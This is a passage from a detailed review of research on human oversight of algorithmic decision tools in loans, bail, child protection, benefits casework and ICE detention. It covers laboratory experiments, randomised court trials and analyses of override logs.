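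In the loans task, the score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. The refusal rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, even though lower risk estimates should lead to fewer refusals. Green and Chen infer that the score made people more averse to risk. In their statistical model, participants refused an applicant with an estimated risk of 30% 8.7% of the time without the score and 18.8% with it.

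They then simulated what would have happened if the score had improved the estimates and changed nothing else:

| Simulated loan decisions | No score | Score changes only the risk estimates | Score also changes how people weigh risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications refused | 22.2% | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Decisions that fit what the borrower later did | 70.8% | 75.6% | 70.7% |

Green and Chen's main finding, that the score reduced government aid by 8.3%, is the difference between the last two columns. Aid hardly changed compared with having no score. An agency that compared its refusal rates before and after installing such a tool would see almost no difference and might conclude that its officials were ignoring the score.

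In the bail task, the score made participants more lenient towards defendants they thought safe and harsher towards those they thought dangerous. At an estimated risk of 30%, the likelihood of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points, and at 60% it rose by 8.7. Overall detention dropped from 44.5% to 42.1%, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, and the gap between their detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. Green and Chen don't know why the score affected the two tasks differently. They suggest that people already think about risk when they consider bail, so the score strengthened that habit, whereas in the loans task it introduced a new concern about risk.

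Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, although they were paying more attention to risk, according to Green and Chen's analysis. If officials are similar, an official who sincerely says the score has not changed how she decides may be wrong.

The study's weak point is that one group estimated the risks and another made the decisions. The estimators could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy and the deciders could not, so the estimators had more reason to use the score. If the deciders paid less attention to it, their own sense of the risk would have fallen by less than 14 points, and the refusal rate might have stayed steady without any change in values. The deciders did seem to use the score to some extent, since refusals tended to fall most for the applicants whose estimated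 risk fell most. Green and Chen say their data rule out another explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates. The study leaves uncertain how much of the effect was a change in values. Either way, more accurate estimates did not lead to the decisions that supporters of these tools expect.

### Professionals overseeing a biased tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, on people who choose between applicants for a living. The "applicants" were 528 Italians and Germans who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to give back. The researchers trained models to predict how well the applicants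 had done. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, and a "generic" version also used gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each reviewed 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one applicant from every pair. A third had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic one. The choices had a small effect on each professional's pay, which depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had performed.

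The professionals followed the generic tool as readily as the fair one. Without a tool, they had favoured women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained. With the generic tool, they discriminated against both women and Italians, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to make overseers aware of a tool's limits, but in this experiment that awareness did not prevent discrimination.

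These professionals followed the advice in only 55% of cases, according to Gaudeul and colleagues, when choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched it 50% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by always following either tool than they did by making their own choices. They rejected much useful advice, yet the tool's bias still affected their decisions. Even a modest influence is enough to bias decisions if it always favours the same group.

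The researchers conclude that people were more likely to follow the generic tool when its bias matched their own preferences. Such agreement is not enough to show selective adherence, because it does not show that the tool influenced anyone. A banker who prefers male borrowers will often agree with a tool that favors men even if he never looks at it. Comparing the effect of personal preferences with and without a tool is more informative, and that effect was about the same with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. The tool's bias seems to have added to the professionals' own prejudices without strengthening them.

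The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the Centre's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't show that overseers are unable to correct a biased tool. These professionals had no incentive to correct it, since they earned money for picking high performers and lost nothing by discriminating. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An agency that wants its staff to correct a tool's bias would at least have to tell them that this is part of the job and judge their work accordingly.

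### Language models and planted errors

The tools in these experiments produced a number, a grade or a prediction. Language models can instead explain a rule, summarise a file or draft a letter. There is still little experimental evidence on how public officials use such text. Evidence from nonprofit caseworkers is a close substitute, although they help people apply for benefits and have no authority to decide a claim.

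Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions about benefit programmes such as SNAP and had experts verify the answers. They recruited caseworkers from outreach organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. The others saw chatbot suggestions, and the researchers set the overall accuracy of these suggestions at levels from 53% to 100%, so they knew which ones were wrong.

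The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. This is a large benefit for families that need to know which programmes they can apply for, and an argument against keeping such tools away from caseworkers. The gap between the two accuracy figures also means that caseworkers went against a correct suggestion on roughly a fifth of the questions or more, mistakes that would look like independent judgment in an override log.

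On the easy questions, where caseworkers without a chatbot did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would get an easy question right unaided, only 25 would after a wrong suggestion. The chatbot would have changed the answers of at least 50 people who would otherwise have been right, which is a direct measure of how much the tool decides in practice.

This weakens one argument for human oversight, that officials will at least catch obvious errors. The caseworkers as a group had the knowledge to do so but mostly did not use it. They trusted the chatbot too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right, so telling them to be either more or less sceptical would fix only one of these problems.

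The chatbot's developer, Nava, helped to evaluate it, and one of its employees co-authored the experiment. Nava therefore has an interest in good results, though that hardly explains the finding about wrong suggestions. Nava's own report, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, found the clearest gains among newer staff, who may also be the least able to recognise a bad answer. The evaluation included a 14-week pilot in ordinary work, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* notes that use tended to decline over time. The experiment always showed the suggestion on the screen, but at work caseworkers have to open the chatbot first, so both its benefits and its errors will reach fewer cases.

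An official reading a summary has a harder task than these caseworkers, who answered multiple-choice questions and so had the right answer on the screen next to the wrong suggestion. If a summary of our applicant's file leaves out her employer's letter, or a drafted refusal skips an argument in her favour, the official can't tell from the screen that anything is missing. The caseworker experiment may well understate, then, how often officials would miss errors in summaries and drafts. To measure that, researchers would have to plant omissions in summaries of realistic files and count how many officials noticed.

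### From the experiment to the office

None of these experiments took place in a working benefits office. The differences between the experiments and a real office don't all bias the results in the same direction, though critics sometimes treat the setting as a reason to dismiss the experiments.

In these experiments, no one was jailed or lost food assistance because of a participant's answer. With so little at stake, participants may follow advice that they would check more carefully at work, which would make the experiments overstate automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021) supports this, noting that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information.

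But accountability helps only if the agency cares about both kinds of mistake. An official who wrongly overrides a warning has to explain herself, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the software. As the ACLU of Michigan observed, a wrongful denial does not count against a state's payment error rate. The pressures of a real office therefore probably make officials more likely than participants in an experiment to follow a tool's warning about overpayment, and may make them less likely to follow its recommendation to approve.

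Experiments probably understate selective adherence because participants know that researchers will read their answers, and some will hide a prejudice that they would act on in a private, routine decision.

Using lay participants may also make oversight look worse than it is, because experienced officials know the rules, have seen many files and should catch more errors. The Dutch studies offer some support for this, since the ethnic bias did not reappear among civil servants. But Green and Chen point out that judges show many of the same biases as laypeople, and that professional investors and bankers can be more susceptible to some of them. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed mock sentences. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. Green and Chen also cite evidence that experts make worse use of algorithmic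 forecasts than laypeople do. The European professionals, who gave up money by disregarding good advice, fit that pattern. Expertise probably makes people more willing to disagree with a tool, but not necessarily in the right cases.

The lack of a real caseload in these experiments most likely makes oversight look better than it is. Green and Chen's participants worked quickly, finishing the whole experiment in 19 minutes on average, and real bail hearings can also last only a few minutes. But the participants did the experiment only once and had no queue of cases waiting. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on a tool.

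Repetition may make this worse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers, and became worse at spotting even obvious errors when the advice later went wrong. The paper gives no sample sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Experimenters also tend to plant many errors so that they have enough to count. A worker whose tool is wrong once in 50 cases will see long runs of good advice and have less reason to look for mistakes.

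Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which participants failed to learn over several rounds to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked. Learning may be harder still in a benefits office, where a worker who wrongly denies a claim finds out only if the family appeals.

Participants in these experiments generally decide alone, whereas officials have supervisors and can consult colleagues. Being watched seems to make people rely on a tool less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who classified images followed AI advice less often when their reliance on it was public. Randomly reversing 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers with no audience reproduced the drop. Discussion can also make people more selective about which scores they heed. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated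 Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing their cases and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Studies of people working alone therefore probably overstate how much attention officials pay to middling scores, but are less likely to overstate it for the very high scores that flag a family for investigation.

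## Field trials and natural experiments in courts and child protection

To learn how a tool affects real decisions, researchers have to study officials at their ordinary work. A field trial does this using random assignment, as in a laboratory experiment. For example, a court might show judges a risk score in even-numbered cases and hide it in odd-numbered ones. The decisions in the odd-numbered cases would then show what the judges would probably have done in the even-numbered cases without the score.

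Most agencies don't introduce tools this way, so researchers also look for natural experiments, in which a new law or an accident creates a similar comparison. Suppose a policy takes effect on 1 June under which judges should no longer ask low-risk defendants for bail money, and nothing changes for high-risk defendants. If release without bail money then rises from 40% to 55% in the low-risk group and from 10% to 12% in the high-risk group, other changes in the courts probably account for about two points of the low-risk group's rise, and the policy for the other 13. But something else may have affected only the low-risk group that summer, which would make this estimate wrong.

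### Outcomes that nobody sees

Finding out whether the tool improved the decisions is harder. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. A child protection agency that doesn't investigate a family may never learn what was happening in the home. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the official's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Comparing the crimes of released defendants doesn't solve it, because a judge who released only the ten safest people out of 100 would have an excellent record on that measure even if most of the other 90 would have behaved well.

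Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment gets around part of the problem. Count it as a mistake when a judge releases someone who then offends, or demands bail money from someone who would not have offended. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| Hypothetical results | Judge has no score | Judge has the score |
|---|---|---|
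| Released and offended | 150 | 130 |
| Released and did not offend | 550 | 570 |
| Faced a demand for bail money | 300 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many of the 300 in either group would have behaved if released. But because the groups were assigned at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would behave. If 20 more of these people went free in the second group, about 20 fewer of them must have faced bail. The judge also released 20 fewer people who offended, so the score prevented about 40 mistakes. This comparison shows whether the score helped, even though we can't say how many mistakes the judge made in total. The method requires that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave.

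### One score in two court systems

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score that American judges use soon after an arrest, when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It rates, on a scale of 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and flags a risk of violent crime. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of US jurisdictions were still giving it to judges in June 2026.

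The first randomised trial of the PSA ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, and little effect on racial differences. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but these results were preliminary.

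Imai, Shin and colleagues report a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing, and are much stricter. The published counts and percentages for both trials allow a comparison:

| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
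| Released without cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Released without cash bail when the PSA advised against it | 56.7% | 48.4% | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In Dane County, the judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points. The overall release rate hardly changed, because the judge released more of the people the PSA rated as low risk and fewer of those it rated as high risk. In Utah, agreement also rose by about six percentage points, but the judges there had been stricter than the PSA's recommendations, so most of the change was towards release.

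Sampling error aside, the PSA therefore changed at least one in 20 decisions in each place, and probably more. Judges still went against the recommendation in a quarter of cases in Dane County and about half in Utah. This fits the broader literature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find in *Man and Machine* that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

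In Dane County, the changes did not make decisions more accurate. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same rate of mistakes with the PSA as without it. In Utah, according to Imai and colleagues, decisions made with the PSA look better the more harmful one considers cash bail itself, for instance because people lose jobs when they can't pay.

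Both trials may understate the PSA's effect. A judge who sees the score in half of his cases may learn which factors affect it and apply this to the other half, which would shrink the difference between the two halves. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can alter the measured effect on decisions.

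### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky is a common example of judges ignoring a risk assessment tool. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk rating. Megan Stevenson, the first to study the policy, found only a small rise in pretrial release. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue from the Kentucky case that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

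Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same policy with data from 2011 to 2013 and found a large effect. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was rated low, moderate or high. After that, the rating was calculated the same way and only the recommendation was new. If judges use a tool only for information about risk, adding a recommendation to a rating they can already see should change nothing.

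Yet decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had not been doing, and this may explain part of the rise. To estimate how often judges had already been using the ratings, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. They seemed to have been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. She also checked people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, because judges learned nothing new from their ratings. Decisions without money bail rose for this group too, by about 15 percentage points.

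The two accounts of Kentucky are compatible. Albright measured the type of bail judges set, while Stevenson found a small rise in releases from jail. Some defendants given money bail pay it and are released, so judges can change many bail decisions with a much smaller effect on who stays in jail. Whether the judges "followed" the tool depends a lot on whether one counts bail decisions or releases.

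In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) reported that the recommendations also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Nobody seems to have intended this effect, and it can occur even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, for instance if the judges who see more Black defendants follow the recommendations less often.

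Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides reducing risk. A judge may, for example, see a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy even though young people reoffend more often. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. They also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

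There was no detectable gain in public safety and no net fall in imprisonment, even though judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, as Stevenson noted in the abstract of a talk in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). The abstract also reports racial disparities in both the scores and how judges applied them.

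If judges' use of the Virginia tool did decline, an agency that measured its effect in the first year would have overstated its lasting influence. Early measurement can also misjudge the risk of rubber-stamping. Officials may come to rely on a tool more or less over time, and a pilot of a few months will miss either change.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides a tool's recommendation may have information the tool lacks, or she may be making a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang investigated which is more common, using bail decisions in a US city. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025. The data begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

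Researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Studies of this kind use the fact that chance largely determines which judge gets a case, and that some judges release far more people than others. Lenient judges release some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and how those defendants behave provides some evidence about the missing outcomes.

Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An override log that pooled all the judges would hide this difference and make careless judges' overrides look like independent judgment.

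In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the PSA's recommendation would tend to produce more mistakes than the judge made, whether or not the judge had the PSA. The PSA recommended cash bail too often, especially for people who would not have committed a crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made the decisions worse.

Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection, that the Dane County trial evaluated a single judge. That may explain why the trial found a judge who beat the algorithm, since such a result would not be very surprising if one judge in ten could do so.

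The judge's overrides could also have reduced mistakes because the local formula in Dane County was stricter than he was, even if he was no better than the PSA at predicting who would offend. As Albright stresses, a recommendation differs from a prediction because someone has to decide how much risk justifies bail. In Dane County, the formula set that threshold. A less strict formula based on the same ratings might have done better against the judge.

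Both studies are also limited as tests of good judgment, because they treat a decision as right or wrong according to what the defendant would do if released. A risk score does not measure whether bail would change that behavior. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would not be rearrested whether or not bail was required, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without bail, and those who would be rearrested only if bail was required. Two people with the same high score can belong to different groups, so a judge who demands bail from only one of them may be right. The same problem arises when an agency decides which families to investigate.

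### The Colorado child protection trial

The best evidence that people and a tool can improve on each other comes from a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning to review new reports of possible child abuse or neglect. They could investigate only about 30% of the reports and often had only minutes to decide.

From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children. It tested a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the child protection agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The tool drew mainly on the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves, and it did not use the new allegation. For half of the families, chosen at random, a team could see the score after hearing the report. Using the tool was voluntary, and teams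 recorded the scores in at least 73% of the cases where they were available. Grimon and Mills updated their paper on the trial in February 2026.

They used statewide hospital records to fill in the missing outcomes. A hospital treats a broken arm whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so the records cover both investigated and uninvestigated children. When the team could see a family's score, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a drop from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. A broader index of harm, combining six kinds of hospital visit, also fell. The agency did not investigate more families overall, so the reductions must have come mostly from investigating different ones.

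These results are promising but not strong. The fall in injuries alone misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the fall in the combined index only just meets it (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. The tool's developers supported the study, which belongs to a research programme that the lead developer helps to run. However, the hospital records came from outside the agency, and the developers did not have them. When workers tried to open the score and found it unavailable, the children did no better than those without the tool.

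The rate of investigation was almost the same at every score, with or without the tool. An agency that checked only how often its staff acted on high scores would probably have called the tool a failure. Yet the children whom teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards when the score was available. Neither group had been investigated at that point, so the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

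Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers no longer had to piece together the family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes support this to some extent. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior" that place the report in time. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Workers also had a good reason not to follow high scores automatically, since within the past year the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have added little.

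Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with low scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with low scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. This result would be important if it held elsewhere, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. The harm index also fell more for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, though the differences could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for these differences, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how their software ran the test.

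The researchers also asked whether the agency would have done better by using the score alone to decide which cases to investigate. They could not test this directly because the law requires the agency to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers with the tool did at least as well as the algorithm alone, although the difference was within the margin of error. Using the algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, without clear evidence that this would have reduced harm to their children.

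When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all new referrals. Other agencies have adopted similar tools, but the county's results may not apply to them. Grimon and Mills cite a trial at another agency that found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. That trial could not reliably detect effects on children, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. It also assigned the tool to teams by the day, so families reported again could switch groups.

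### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Colorado tool mostly worked as intended, but a fault in a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, let researchers see what happened when such a tool malfunctioned. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the episode in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers on the county's child abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For some families, the system miscalculated inputs about their past contact with child welfare, so the workers saw a wrong score.

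This was close to an ideal test of oversight because the error was real and the workers were not trying to impress an experimenter. Suppose a family had three earlier investigations, but the tool counted none and produced a low score. A worker who relied on the score would be less likely to send an investigator than one who looked at the family's actual history.

When a score was mistakenly low, the workers often relied on their experience and other information and sent an investigator anyway, according to the summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They could do this because they still had access to the correct records. The county's data system held hundreds of facts about the people in each referral, and the workers also knew what the caller had said.

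The Allegheny workers did much better than the caseworkers in the chatbot experiment, who usually accepted wrong answers to questions they could have answered themselves. But the Allegheny fault was one that good records can expose. If the model had instead given too much weight to poverty, every input would have matched the file, and looking up the family's history would not have revealed the problem. The study therefore supports relying on officials to catch bad data much more than it supports relying on them to catch a bad model. It also shows why replacing the original records with a summary would be dangerous, since the workers would then have had nothing to check the score against.

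### Why officials responded so differently

Workers in Allegheny and Colorado had information that the tool lacked, which explains some of the difference. The Colorado workers also knew what the tool was missing. Managers trained them with examples such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no history, which they had to investigate despite a low score. Grimon and Mills suggest that limiting the tool's inputs may have helped, because workers understood that judging the new allegation was their job.

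But extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges' overrides were no better than random, even though judges normally know things about a case that an algorithm doesn't. An official can check a miscounted investigation against a file, but an impression that a defendant seems trustworthy is harder to test, and a judge who jails him never finds out whether she was wrong. Information also doesn't seem to determine how far officials follow a tool. The PSA raised agreement by about the same amount in Dane County, where the judge heard from lawyers, as in Utah, where judges had only a file.

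Albright's results suggest that a government can change many decisions by attaching a default recommendation to a score, without improving the score. The fall in releases from immigration detention, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence for this. Albright notes that the agency changed its risk predictions when it removed the release recommendation, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendation.

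In Allegheny County, guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases, which makes sense if workers are missing children in obvious danger. In Colorado, when the score was hidden from workers, top-scoring children whom teams did not investigate later suffered far more harm than average, but when workers could see the score, such children suffered only slightly more. Grimon and Mills conclude that a mandatory rule would have added little in Colorado, because workers using the score at their own discretion had already found most of these children.

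A recommendation can also protect an official from blame, which is how Albright explains the Kentucky results. If a judge releases someone without bail and that person commits a crime, she can answer that the state's own tool recommended the release. This makes leniency less risky for her even if the recommendation gives her no new information about the defendant. Albright's data fit this explanation well but don't prove it. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted from them, or it may have changed how much weight they thought risk deserved.

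Evidence from elections makes the blame explanation more plausible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges about to face re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants reoffended or missed court. The judges had presumably not become better at recognising danger, but releasing someone whom a tool had publicly marked as dangerous had become riskier for them.

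In Colorado, workers faced no professional penalty for ignoring the score, and a team had to decide unanimously what to do. No one person was accountable for going against a high score, which may have made it easier to judge each family on its merits. Grimon and Mills could not test this because no workers in the county decided alone, which left no comparison group for the teams.

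## Override records and interviews from working systems

An agency that gives the same tool to all its officials has no comparison group, but its computers usually log what the tool recommended and what each official did. Researchers have obtained such a log from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE officers decide whether to detain the immigrants they arrest or release them while their cases continue. The agency detains more than 350,000 people a year (Evans and Koulish, *Manipulating Risk*, 2020).

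Since 2012, these officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It reviews a person's history and rates the risk that they will endanger the public and the risk that they will disappear, each as low, medium or high. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, hoped to reduce detention by reserving it for people who posed one of these risks.

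According to The Intercept (2020), the tool could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of release on bond, or outright release, or it could refer the case to a supervisor. An officer who disagreed with a recommendation had to type an explanation, and a supervisor could overrule both the officer and the tool.

### Why ICE's override rate fell

Published override rates for this tool range from almost nothing to well over half. Vice reported some of these rates from a 2015 review by the Department of Homeland Security. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, used records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, obtained under freedom of information law. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied ICE's June 2017 change to the tool and looked separately at recommendations to release and to detain.

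| Source | Period | Rate covers | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security review, relayed by Vice | First year of use | The tool's recommendations | Nearly 22% |
| Homeland Security review, relayed by Vice | After changes to the tool in 2014 | The tool's recommendations | 7.6% |
| Koulish and Calvo | Year after the November 2012 election | Officers' objections, one version of the tool | Fell from 30% to just over 15% |
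| Koulish and Calvo | Approach to the November 2016 election | Officers' objections | Rose from about 4% to almost 14% |
| Hausman | Before June 2017 | Recommendations to release | Well over half |
| Hausman | Before June 2017 | Recommendations to detain | Almost zero |

The fall from 22% to 7.6% is more likely to have come from ICE changing the tool to match its officers' judgments than from officers no longer checking its ratings. Koulish and Calvo count 19 versions between 2012 and 2016, and describe policymakers adding, deleting and re-weighting items to reduce the number of objections. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, so the easiest way to reduce objections was to make the tool stricter. In the journal version of their paper, Koulish and Calvo (2021) say that the officers' dissent informed more punitive versions of the scoring rules.

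In the example of the two offices, the tool's recommendations stayed fixed, so we only had to ask how far officials followed them. At ICE, an individual officer in 2015 may have followed the tool in almost every case, but officers as a group had helped determine what it recommended.

Human oversight worked poorly in this case. The Obama administration expected officers to favour detention and introduced the tool partly to counter that. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who advised Obama, supported it as a "nudge", which leaves people free to choose but makes one option easier. Officers could still detain someone the tool rated as low risk, but they had to explain why. They overrode the tool often enough that the administration changed it.

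Officers' objections also rose and fell while the tool stayed the same. Koulish and Calvo think politics explains part of this. ICE agents had sued the Obama administration over its immigration policy in 2012, and the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump in 2016. Objecting may have been a form of protest as well as a judgment about the person in the file. The researchers also report a measurable change in the days after the endorsement.

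A second explanation is that officers judge each case against the others they have seen. Koulish and Calvo give the example of an officer in Phoenix with two files, one on a non-violent man whom the tool rates as low risk and one on a violent sex offender. She may accept both ratings if she reads the sex offender's file second, but reading it first may make her less willing to believe that the other man is safe. In the data, officers' objections did vary with the mix of risks at their local office.

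These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than that from the court trials, because nobody assigned cases to officers at random. ICE may simply have arrested different people in late 2016. Koulish and Calvo used a statistical method to separate changes in the cases from changes in the officers' tolerance, but it works only for differences that appear in the records. The weekly pattern they found, with more objections on Thursdays and fewer on Fridays, could also reflect which arrests reach the office on which days. Whatever the cause, an inspector who sampled a single month in 2016 could have reported an override rate of 4% or 14% for similar work, depending on the month.

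Officers objected more to low ratings for danger than for flight risk. Koulish and Calvo point out that releasing someone who then commits a crime carries a greater social and professional risk than releasing someone who disappears. An officer who wrongly detains a harmless person faces much less of this risk.

The law also requires ICE to detain some people whatever the tool recommends. Hausman cites research by Koulish that found these people were no more likely to pose a significant risk than people ICE may release. Officers have no choice in these mandatory cases, so any override rate that includes them makes officers look more deferential than they are.

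### ICE removes the recommendation to release

ICE removed the tool's more lenient recommendations one at a time. The tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020). On 5 June 2017, it stopped recommending release. After that, it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and ICE cut these referrals by two-thirds at the same time. The tool soon recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

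Officers and supervisors could still release people. Hausman compared their decisions just before and just after 5 June and found that releases, whether outright or on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly on that date. A gradual hardening of attitudes after the new Trump administration took office in January would have produced a steady decline in releases rather than a sudden drop in June.

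It may seem odd that the change had any effect, given that staff had been rejecting well over half of the recommendations to release. But they had accepted the rest, and after June 2017 similar people came to them with a recommendation to detain, which staff hardly ever rejected. The following invented figures fit Hausman's findings and show how this could happen:

| 1,000 hypothetical cases | Before the change | After the change |
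|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 100 people, of whom staff release 40 | None |
| Tool recommends detention | 690 people, of whom staff release 3 | 930 people, of whom staff release 25 |
| Tool refers the case to a supervisor | 210 people, of whom supervisors release 57 | 70 people, of whom supervisors release 25 |
| Total released | 100 | 50 |
| Recommendations overridden | 63 of 790 (8.0%) | 25 of 930 (2.7%) |

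In this example, staff override detention recommendations more often after the change, but the overall override rate falls by two-thirds because the tool no longer gives the advice they used to reject. A manager who watched only the overall rate might think the tool had improved. The actual override rate after the change must also have been low. Staff released only about 5% of people, and the tool recommended detention for more than 90%, so staff can't have overridden more than about 6% of the detention recommendations.

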